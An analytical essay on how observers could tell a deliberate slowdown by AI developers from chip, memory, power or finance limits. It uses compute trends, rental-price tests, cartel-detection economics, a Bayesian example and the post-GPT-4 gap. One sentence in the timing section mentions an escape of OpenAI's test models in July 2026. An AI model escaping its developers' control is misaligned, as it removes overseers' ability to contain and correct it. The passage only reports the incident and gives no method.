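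Construction schedules have nevertheless produced one pause that observers can date in advance. Since August 2024, the record for computing power in a single data center has grown about 3.3 times a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that no site would be meaningfully larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when larger sites in Iowa and Louisiana should start to bring the record back to its trend. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, Colossus 2 held the record with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Anyone who plots the record in the summer of 2027 will probably see a flat line that begins around the time of Amodei's September essay, but Epoch AI had forecast it from building plans alone three months before the essay.

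### Chips, memory and power

The industry as a whole can't add compute faster than factories make chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. That slowdown happened while developers were buying all the chips they could get. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Shipments can swing a lot from one quarter to the next. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

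Demand for compute has exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the big cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve was growing 3 to 4 times a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10 times a year. Under these conditions, a developer's training compute can stagnate because customers are using the chips.

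An AI chip needs fast memory packaged next to its processor, so a memory shortage can hold back chip production even when processors are plentiful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that shortages of important components sometimes delay chips, and that a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. A memory shortage should leave chip makers with firm orders they can't fill. It should also affect phone and computer makers, who compete for some of the same factory capacity. A decision by Anthropic or OpenAI to train less would not make phones and computers scarcer.

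Power limits where and when chips can run. AI drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. They judge that American construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so power is unlikely to stop growth before the end of the decade, although it can delay individual sites. If power did become the binding constraint, the gap between chips sold and chips in operation would widen.

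Even this fairly optimistic assessment leaves room for a slowdown. Bengio and colleagues write that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, but that the trend of fivefold growth a year would mean a 3,000-fold increase. If both figures start from the same models, 125-fold growth is only about 2.6 times a year.

### Finance, and the supply of other people's chips

Anthropic's expansion is the best recent test of whether money limits compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a program Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and $15.2 billion for five data center projects. Separate companies, not Anthropic, borrowed the money against payments promised by Anthropic and its data center partner,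 Fluidstack. Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if those payments stopped.

This counts against one step of the lead-time argument. The lenders do release the money for the chips in about 16 stages, but each stage depends on equipment being delivered, not on evidence that the previous stage earned a profit. They committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term.

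A shortage of finance would also show in the terms of the debt. Lenders with Broadcom's support and an earlier claim on repayment accepted 5.75% interest, while those without either asked for 8.5%. If lenders were losing confidence in AI, that gap should widen in later deals of the same kind, suppliers would have to guarantee more of the debt, and some projects would find no lender even though chips and sites were available. The large cloud companies may come under pressure sooner. In June 2026, their combined capital expenditure was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to cover the difference.

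A more distant limit is that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI calculates that if the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total.

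Once the leading developers hold most of the world's chips, their compute can keep quadrupling each year only if the world's total compute grows faster than it does now. By Epoch AI's newer estimate, chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49 times a year, so 70% annual growth in spending buys about 2.5 times as much compute each year, which matches the growth in chip sales. To quadruple the compute bought each year, spending would have to grow 4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. Unless AI transforms the economy first, the leading developers' compute growth will have to fall toward 2.5 times a year. An observer could recognize this cause of the slowdown because those developers would still hold most of the world's chips.

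### From compute to capabilities

A slowdown in compute should also slow capabilities, and by more than the loss of training compute alone would suggest. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures capability by time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

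The model assumes that time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. New methods come from experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ describes how much extra experimental compute helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A grows slowly, the fraction rises and progress speeds up; if A grows quickly, the fraction falls and progress slows. It settles where both parts grow at the same rate, so that

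growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, so C and E grow together. They then use the steady past growth of both compute and time horizon to infer that a given percentage increase in training compute always produces the same percentage increase in time horizon. The growth rate of time horizon is therefore proportional to that of research compute, so halving one halves the other. These are logarithmic rates, so half of fivefold growth is √5 ≈ 2.2-fold growth, and the doubling time of time horizon would go from 7 months to 14.

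The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. The most demanding milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

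The evidence for the model is limited but not negligible. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models share methods but differ in size, time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Accounting for this leveling off lengthens the delays, so that a one-week time horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes the results less. Halving compute growth would then cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

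If a developer's compute growth has slowed, slower algorithmic progress isn't independent evidence of restraint. A developer that is short of chips runs fewer experiments and finds fewer improvements, so its compute growth and algorithmic progress slow together without any decision to slow either. OpenAI's 2025 projections are a reasonable baseline for what it meant to do, because they predate the pacing debate. A later plan might already include some restraint, and a developer that followed it exactly would appear to show none.

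The model's most contestable assumption is that compute, rather than human or AI labor, limits the discovery of new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, drops this assumption and lets better AI speed up AI research. In its calibration, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. It estimates that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising. Even below the threshold, this feedback can offset part of a compute shortage. If it gets stronger, capabilities may stay on trend while compute falls behind, and the delays Whitfill and colleagues projected would be too long.

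### An earlier forecast of a slowdown

Predictions that compute growth must soon slow date back to at least 2022, when Lohn and Musser wrote in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a slowdown was imminent and might already have begun. They cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and data bottlenecks between processors in very large models. All three are still limits in 2026.

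Lohn and Musser started from a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. According to the forum post *On AI and Compute*, OpenAI found that the compute used by the largest projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown almost 11-fold a year. They thought it almost certain that this rate couldn't continue, and it didn't. But training compute for the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. CSET expected researchers to shift partly away from using ever more compute, and advised governments to invest in talent rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. Developers instead raised the money, bought the chips and learned to manage the traffic between processors.

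The forecast was therefore right about the rate but largely wrong about its significance. Part of the apparent slowdown may never have happened. When Epoch AI reexamined the data in 2022, it found a doubling time of about six months for the whole deep learning era, so the 3.5-month trend may have come from which projects OpenAI chose. Over three years, the 2018 trend implies growth of about 1,250-fold, while fivefold growth a year gives 125-fold. The 2018 trend would have badly misled anyone looking for restraint, because compute would have fallen nine-tenths short of it even though developers were racing.

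### How large a departure would stand out

Some baselines have a small margin of error. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the large cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. The error was below 1%, so even a modest shortfall would have been obvious. But the contracts that make a quarter's spending so predictable would also have hidden any restraint that began that February.

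Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the largest data center in January 2028 runs from 3.6 million to 7.6 million H100 equivalents. The largest data center would have to be about 30% below the middle of that range to look unusual. Epoch AI expects that to be Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which should have 3.7 million by then. Construction plans alone thus put the largest data center almost at the lower edge of the range, and a delay of a few weeks could push it below.

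The range is much wider for training compute. Growth should be between 4 and 6 times a year if the old trend continues, but it could be as low as 2.3 times if runs stop getting longer. After two years, unrestrained developers could therefore have increased the largest run by anywhere from about 5 to 36 times. A developer that deliberately limited itself to tripling its training compute each year would reach 9 times, which is 64% below the 25 times that fivefold annual growth would give but still well inside the range. Errors in the estimates for individual models can widen the range further. A developer's restraint would stand out in this series alone only if it cut its growth from 5 times a year to less than about 2.3 times and kept it there for two years.

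## Telling the causes apart with prices, quantities and timing

Only drastic restraint would stand out in training compute alone, so observers need other evidence. A chip shortage, a lack of money and a deliberate decision to slow down can all produce the same compute figure, but they differ in how they affect chip prices and company accounts, and in when growth resumes.

### Three ceilings

Governments usually give their orders in public, so an observer can often check for an imposed slowdown first and set it aside. The earlier formula then has three ceilings:

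C = min(S, F, R)

S is the compute suppliers can deliver, F is the compute the developer can finance at an acceptable return, and R is the compute the developer allows itself.

An observer who sees only C cannot tell the three causes apart, and measuring C more precisely would show only that no ceiling is below it. To establish restraint, the observer has to show that both S and F are above C.

A promise reduces the developer's compute only when R is the lowest ceiling, and the reduction is then min(S, F) − R. A promise to stay below 120 units has no effect while suppliers can deliver only 100. If S rises to 180 the next year and F is 150, keeping the promise means giving up 30 units. The developer's behavior after a shortage ends is therefore a much better test of its promise than its behavior during the shortage.

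An observer can also watch how a developer responds when one limit on its compute changes. If a delivery of chips comes early, a developer that was short of chips will use more compute, but one that had reached its own limit will not. Anthropic's decision to rent all of Colossus 1 in May 2026 is hard to reconcile with a self-imposed limit on its total compute at that time, though Anthropic could still have limited the compute it used for capability research.

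### The price test

A chip shortage lowers the quantity rented and raises the price, as customers compete for the remaining chips. Weak demand lowers both. Suppose customers want 140 − 10P thousand chips at a rental price of P dollars an hour, and suppliers offer 20 + 20P thousand. Supply equals demand at $4 an hour, with 100,000 chips rented. The table shows what happens if either supply or demand falls by 30,000 chips at every price.

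| Change | Price per hour | Chips rented |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | 100,000 |
| Suppliers offer 30,000 fewer at any price | $5 | 90,000 |
| Customers want 30,000 fewer at any price | $3 | 80,000 |
| A developer chooses to rent 30,000 fewer | $3 | 80,000 |
| A developer moves 30,000 from research to serving customers | $4 | 100,000 |

The test separates a shortage from weak demand, but a developer that chooses to rent fewer chips has the same effect on the market as one whose customers have lost interest. If the developer showing restraint instead keeps the chips and uses them to serve customers, neither the price nor the quantity changes.

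That last case is the most likely one for Anthropic. The company told investors that customer demand exceeded its available compute and that it ran its compute as a single pool for all purposes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. While customers are waiting, any chips that researchers give up can go to them. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, made a similar argument, Inc. Russia reported. He thought that even if frontier models improved 20% to 30% more slowly, the market's economics would not change, because more users and longer agent tasks would still need the compute. Murphy has a large stake in that being true, but the argument is sound as long as customers are waiting for compute.

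A dip of a few months in one price series is weak evidence about demand. Rental prices in early 2026, for example, were harder to interpret than those later in the year. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on data from the firm Ornn, says that rents for Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200 fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their January level. Anyone who applied the price test then might have concluded that demand was weak. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and its *AI Value Capture* reported that prices for one-year H100 contracts had risen 40% from their low in October 2025.

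By October, chip rents had clearly risen. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gave increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian report gave 143%, 111% and 54%, citing the same source. It may have used a different comparison, since 143% is also the largest amount by which any chip's rent exceeded the level predicted by steady depreciation. Old chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so even a flat price can be a sign of scarcity.

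Purchase prices are less useful because they may not reflect a shortage. When a seller holds its price, buyers wait longer instead. SemiAnalysis noted that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, while Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC had barely raised their prices in response to the boom.

Prices also kept rising after the pacing debate began. Less than three weeks after Amodei's September essay, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. This is some evidence that developers had not cut their total demand for chips, but almost no evidence about how they divided those chips between research and customers.

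A lack of finance can move chip rents in either direction. Rents fall if developers can't raise money and so rent fewer chips, but they rise if the companies that build data centers can't raise money and so open less capacity. In October 2026, investors were selling shares in debt-heavy cloud companies such as CoreWeave while chip rents were climbing. If lenders had pulled back too, the resulting rise in rents would have looked just like one caused by a chip shortage.

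### Idle chips, unspent cash and timing

Idle chips would show that chip supply is not the limit. Restraint would probably not leave chips idle, though, because a developer with customers waiting would rather sell the capacity. Chips can also be idle because the building has no power yet or because nobody wants them. A developer giving up chips it could have kept would be more informative. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can end its SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice from 2027. If it did so while rents were rising and it had plenty of cash, neither supply nor finance would easily explain the decision. An observer would still have to check whether cheaper chips had arrived from Google or Amazon.

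Unspent cash is evidence that F is above C. Muppidi and Hirsch put Anthropic's cash and readily accessible investments at about $132 billion at the end of June 2026, enough for more than seven years of compute at the rate it was then spending. Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Money was therefore not what limited Anthropic's compute that summer. That leaves supply and restraint as possible causes, and the waiting customers point to supply. However, the cash is small compared with Anthropic's possible later bills. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a New York Times tally in which the contracts listed in the October prospectus could total up to $807 billion, about six times as much.

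Developers that buy from the same market can be compared with one another. A worldwide memory shortage should slow all of them to some degree, so if only one slows down, its own decisions become a more plausible cause. The comparison works best when the developers have similar suppliers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a fault in Google's chip production could slow it without affecting a developer that relies on Nvidia. Rivals may also take the chips that a restrained developer gives up, in which case the gap between them overstates the restraint. If two developers have 100 chips each and one gives up 10 that the other then rents, the gap is 20, twice the actual restraint.

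The date of a slowdown can help identify its cause, because a decision to hold back often follows an event, such as the escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026. A developer can move chips out of capability research within days of such an incident, while changes in chip supply or lending would take much longer to have the same effect. The slowdown must follow the incident closely to be strong evidence of restraint. If serious incidents happened at random about once a month, a slowdown with an unrelated cause would have about a 37% chance of starting within two weeks after one. For a three-day window the chance is about 9%, so daily records of compute allocation would be far more useful than quarterly accounts. Even when the timing is close, the incident may also have frightened customers and insurers, and the company may be slowing down for their sake.

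If a developer says it will wait until some condition is met, an observer can check whether it resumes when that happens. Meeting a security condition, for example, doesn't relieve a chip shortage, so a developer that was really short of chips would still be slow afterward. The check works only if the developer wrote the condition down in advance and somebody else can judge whether it has been met. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic alone would decide when its security and alignment work was good enough to start the training run it had postponed. A company in that position could wait for new chips and then declare the condition met.

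### How economists detect cartels

Comparing developers does not work if they all hold back together, which is what Amodei wants them to do. Economists who study cartels have a similar problem. Cartel members agree to keep output low and prices high, but high costs can produce the same output and price without any agreement.

Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, worked out when market data can settle the question. Suppose customers buy Q = a − bP, and producing one more unit costs c₀ + c₁Q. Competing firms produce until that cost equals the price. A cartel stops earlier, because it takes into account that each extra unit lowers the price of all the others. Bresnahan covers both cases, and those in between, with one number, λ:

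P = c₀ + (c₁ + λ/b) × Q

λ is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. An economist who observes only prices and quantities can estimate the whole bracket but can't divide it into its two parts. Suppose b is 10 and the bracket is 0.15. The firms may be competing with c₁ = 0.15, or they may be a cartel with lower costs and c₁ = 0.05.

More customers would not resolve this. If c₀ is 5 and demand is 300 − 10P, both industries sell 100 units at a price of 20. If demand rises to 350 − 10P, both sell 120 units at 23. Bresnahan's solution was to look for an event that changes how sensitive customers are to price, such as a change in the price of a substitute. If demand becomes 500 − 20P, customers still buy 100 units at a price of 20, so competing firms have no reason to change their price or output. The cartel, however, would earn more by cutting its price to about 18.3 and selling about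 133 units, which distinguishes the two industries. Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, corrected a later generalization of this result and showed that such a rotation of demand is necessary and sufficient for identifying conduct.

*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter 1983) is the classic application to a known cartel. It examines the Joint Executive Committee, a group of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when cartels were still legal in the United States. Each railroad could see how many loaded cars the others sent out, but not whether they were giving secret discounts, so it had to infer whether the others were cheating. Porter tested a theory that appears in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter 1984). In this theory, firms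 can't tell a rival's cheating from a fall in demand, and they keep the cartel together by starting a temporary price war whenever market conditions suggest cheating.

Porter had 328 weekly observations from January 1880 to April 1886, and he estimated two equations:

log Q = α₀ − α₁ log P + α₂L + u₁

log P = β₀ + β₁ log Q + β₂I + u₂

Q is the amount of grain shipped and P is the official rate. L indicates whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, I indicates whether the cartel was cooperating, and u₁ and u₂ are random shocks. When the ice melted, ships took some of the grain, so demand for rail transport fell for a reason unrelated to the cartel. Porter could use this to estimate how the railroads set prices. When the cartel broke down into price wars, rates fell for a reason unrelated to how much grain farmers had to move, so he could estimate how shippers responded to rates.

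He ran the analysis once with newspaper reports of price wars and once with a model that inferred which weeks had price wars. Ellison's MIT lecture *Dynamic Competition* gives the results. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds in weeks that the model classified as cooperative and 16 cents in price wars, which took up about 28% of the period. Letting the model infer the price wars raised the share of variation it explained from 0.32 to 0.86. Part of that improvement comes from the method, because the model used the prices themselves to sort the weeks. The model also assumed that the shocks followed a bell curve. Without some such assumption, two kinds of behavior look the same as one kind with unusual shocks.

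A separate historical record later supported Porter's classification. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used an 1893 report to the US Senate to identify 251 weeks in which the cartel had charged the recommended rate. Porter's model had found 246 cooperative weeks, while the press reports implied only 203. Like a developer's announcements, such press reports are informative but sometimes wrong. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, showed how to use them as imperfect evidence.

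Porter's method was less reliable on how strongly the railroads were colluding. If price wars brought rates down to cost, the degree of collusion follows from the estimates:

θ = α₁ × (1 − e^(−β₂))

With Porter's values of 0.8 for α₁ and 0.545 for β₂, θ is about 0.34, roughly the value expected if three firms each chose their own output without any agreement. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, reanalyzed the data and allowed demand shocks to last more than a week. His estimate of α₁ was 1.8, which puts θ at about 0.85, close to a full monopoly. Both studies covered the same railroads and weeks, but the different assumption about demand more than doubled the estimated collusion. An estimate of how much a developer is holding back would depend just as heavily on the assumed counterfactual path.

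Other studies use a period of known behavior as a benchmark. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) found that a model of collusion fitted the US car market in 1954 and 1956, while a model of competition fitted 1955, when there was a price war. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (2024) estimated the costs of container shipping from a competitive period, 1984 to 1990, and treated the higher prices of the cartel years as the effect of collusion. The years before 2026 could serve as a similar benchmark for AI, since developers then seemed to be going as fast as they could. But costs and methods change much faster in AI than in shipping, which makes an earlier period harder to use as a benchmark.

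### What AI data lack

The railroad cartel published its rates and hired people to count cars, so Porter had a price and a quantity for the same service every week. Capability research has no market price, because developers do it for themselves, and they keep its quantity secret. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reported that developers generally keep training compute confidential for competitive reasons, and that an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in disclosing even a rough limit. Chip rental prices are public, but customers, researchers and rivals all use the same chips.

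AI data also contain too few episodes to tell the causes apart. The railroads went through about ten price wars in six years, and even those were too few for Ellison to establish what triggered them. Developers have announced only a handful of delays, and each developer completes only a few large training runs a year. By the time an observer had ten episodes of restraint to compare, the chips and methods used in the first would be obsolete.

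A cartel test would also be poorly suited to detecting restraint in research. A cartel restricts sales to raise prices, so its conduct affects the market that economists observe. A developer that slows its research may sell more of its existing models and even cut their prices, so Bresnahan's λ could be low. λ would be high for a developer that charges far more than its costs because it has few competitors, even if its research goes at full speed.

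Accidental delays at data centers may offer a natural experiment. Suppose a storm or a faulty transformer postpones the opening of a site by three months. If the developer was short of chips, its research should suffer. If it was deliberately using less compute than it had, it can draw on the spare capacity and carry on as planned. Such accidents have nothing to do with the developer's intentions, so a series of them could help to show whether chip supply or the developer's own restraint was limiting its research. Observers would need to know how much compute went to research before and after each delay.

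### An illustrative calculation

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine several uncertain signs. Suppose a developer's capability gains have slowed, and the cause is a supply shortage, a lack of finance or deliberate restraint. In the illustrative numbers below, the first row gives the probability of each cause before any further evidence, and the other rows give the probability of seeing each sign under each cause.

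| | Supply | Finance | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Total spending slows | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chip rental prices rise | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| An audit finds a shift away from capability work | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The observer first learns that total spending has slowed. Multiplying each cause's initial probability by the chance of a slowdown under that cause gives 0.27 for supply, 0.27 for finance and 0.02 for restraint, which add up to 0.56. The probability of restraint therefore falls from 10% to 0.02 / 0.56, or about 4%, because a developer that holds back probably keeps paying for chips under contracts it has already signed. If spending had kept growing while capability gains slowed, the probability of restraint would have risen to about 18%.

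Next, chip rents rise. The products for supply, finance and restraint become 0.216, 0.027 and 0.006, and restraint drops to about 2%. Most of the probability that finance loses goes to supply, which is now at 87%. The price test separates a shortage from a lack of money but adds little to the case for restraint.

Finally, auditors find that the developer has moved compute away from capability work. The products are now 0.00432, 0.00054 and 0.003, so the probability of restraint is about 38%. The audit has a large effect because its finding is 25 times as likely under restraint as under either other cause. A supply shortage is still the most probable explanation, at 55%, because the two earlier signs fitted it so well.

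No outsider has yet published an audit of this kind. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes the nearest example, in which Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. The company's accounts give a rough baseline for measuring a shift. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware, training, research and internal use took at least 52% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later.

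The result depends on the initial probabilities. Starting with 25% for restraint and 37.5% for each of the other causes, the same evidence raises restraint to 65% instead of 38%. An observer might start higher after hearing several chief executives call for a slowdown, although statements are weaker evidence than a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. There are also reasons to start lower. For example, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company planned to use AI to speed up its own research and expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't.

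Multiplying the chances also assumes that the signs are independent once the cause is known. For example, if the observer already knew that supply was the cause, news about rents would not change the odds of what the audit would find. This is doubtful, because when chips are scarce and rents are high, a developer has a strong commercial reason to take compute from its researchers and sell it to customers. Developers were already tightening usage limits in 2026. If this raises the chance of the audit's finding under a supply shortage from 2% to 10%, the probability of restraint is about 12%. An auditor would therefore have to find out where the compute went, since a move to safety work is much harder to explain by a shortage than a move to paying customers.

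### When causes act together

The calculation treats the causes as alternatives, but a developer can be short of chips and hold back at the same time. In the made-up rental market, suppose suppliers offer 30,000 fewer chips and a developer also chooses to rent 30,000 fewer. The two changes cancel out in their effect on price, which stays at $4, but the quantity falls from 100,000 to 70,000. An observer relying on the price test would see no sign of either cause.

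Some slowdowns have causes that can't be cleanly separated. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the smaller pretraining runs of 2025 to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to improve models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have continued the trend of earlier GPT models, would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI could have done the run, but only by taking those chips from customers and experiments, and the more efficient methods made that less worthwhile.

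One cause can also make another more likely. A developer gives up little by pausing while its chips are late, so it is more likely to pause then. To represent this, an observer would have to add combinations of causes as separate hypotheses. Three causes, alone or in combination, give seven hypotheses, and nobody has the data to estimate how likely every sign is under each one.

Correctly identifying the binding constraint can still give a misleading idea of how much it matters. Suppose a developer would have reached 200 units of compute on its earlier trend, but suppliers can deliver only 100, it can finance only 98, and it limits itself to 95. Restraint is the binding constraint, but without it the developer would reach only 98 units, so restraint accounts for just three units of the 105-unit shortfall.

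## Four episodes that could be mistaken for restraint

Between 2023 and early 2026, before any chief executive called for pacing, some measure of AI development stalled or fell four times in a way that outsiders could have mistaken for deliberate restraint. Enough information has since come out to identify the causes with reasonable confidence.

### The gap after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within days, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange one quickly. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. Three weeks after the letter, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for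 some time", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). Epoch AI found no model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until Grok 3 in February 2025. Someone who knew only these facts might conclude that the letter had led to a pause of almost two years.

Altman's statement was narrower than that. He also said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", and SiliconANGLE noted that he gave no sign of pausing work on other models. The only delay he mentioned was the six months OpenAI waited between training GPT-4 and releasing it. That may have been real caution, but it came before the letter and delayed a product's release, not the training of a model.

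There was already good evidence of a chip shortage. In May 2023, Altman met about 20 developers and startup founders in London, and one of them published an account that he later took down at OpenAI's request. Citing that account, *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) reported that a lack of chips was delaying OpenAI's short-term plans and making its services slower and less reliable. Altman also reportedly said that OpenAI would keep building larger models, though only two or three times the size of GPT-4. In September, the chairman of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, said it could meet only about 80% of customers' needs because it lacked capacity to package the chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC* reported that he expected the shortage to last about 18 months, until early 2025.

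OpenAI's later accounts are consistent with the company waiting for hardware. In a 2025 video, the team behind GPT-4.5, the next large model, said they had started the project about two years earlier, knowing that a big new cluster of chips was coming. They worked on it for about a year before the training run began. These details come from Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes, but they agree with OpenAI's statement in May 2024 that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" (OpenAI, 2024). Preparation for GPT-4.5 therefore began at about the time Altman said at MIT that no training was under way, which can also be true because the training run started about a year later.

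Chips were not the only cause. Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that OpenAI had done several training runs for the project, at about half a billion dollars each, with disappointing results. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quoted the Journal as saying that the work had started the moment GPT-4 came out. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a more flattering reason in Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, saying that the company had been largely focused on reasoning models. He had an obvious interest in giving that explanation, but it is probably partly true, since OpenAI did release its first reasoning model in 2024.

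OpenAI may even have accidentally done what the letter asked. Fanatical Futurist (2025) repeated the Journal's account of a training run in mid-2023, within the letter's six months, that tested a design for the next model and went slowly. Meyer (2023), relaying a report in The Information, described the project, Arrakis, as a model that would have made ChatGPT cheaper to run, and said that OpenAI had abandoned it. If OpenAI never meant Arrakis to be more powerful than GPT-4, the letter's pause did not cover the run. An inspector who looked only for larger runs at OpenAI could then have certified that it had paused, although nobody had decided to.

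The length of the gap wasn't unusual either. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) pointed out that GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3. GPT-4.5 followed GPT-4 in less than 24. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told Booth that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about a hundredfold increase in compute, or 5.3 times a year. Chen described GPT-4.5 as the next order of magnitude. If that means ten times GPT-4's training compute, growth was about 3.2 times a year, which is slower but still well within the range to expect from a developer that isn't holding back. Booth was writing in November 2024, when reports of disappointing models had set off an argument about whether AI progress had stalled. None of his interviewees suggested that developers were being careful. They blamed the limits of current methods, a lack of good data or unrealistic expectations, and Sevilla added that another hundredfold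 step might need a million chips, more than any existing cluster had.

Even the letter's organizer, Max Tegmark, did not claim that a pause had happened. Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, told him that there obviously hadn't been one. Tegmark replied that he had never expected a pause immediately and had mainly wanted to make the subject respectable.

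In 2023, an outsider who knew the delivery date of OpenAI's next cluster could have determined whether the company was honoring a six-month pause or waiting for chips. A developer honoring the pause could have started a larger run that September, whereas one short of chips would have started when they arrived. OpenAI started in about the spring of 2024. Even without the delivery date, TSMC's unfilled orders and Altman's plans for larger models strongly suggested a chip shortage.

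### The data center leases of early 2025

In February 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled plans for about two data centers' worth of computing power. In April, Wells Fargo reported that Amazon had paused talks on some new leases, mostly overseas. Quartz called these "early signs of restraint", meaning financial restraint. Both companies said that they were managing capacity as usual and that signed deals still stood. Microsoft kept to its plan to spend $80 billion in the fiscal year ending that June.

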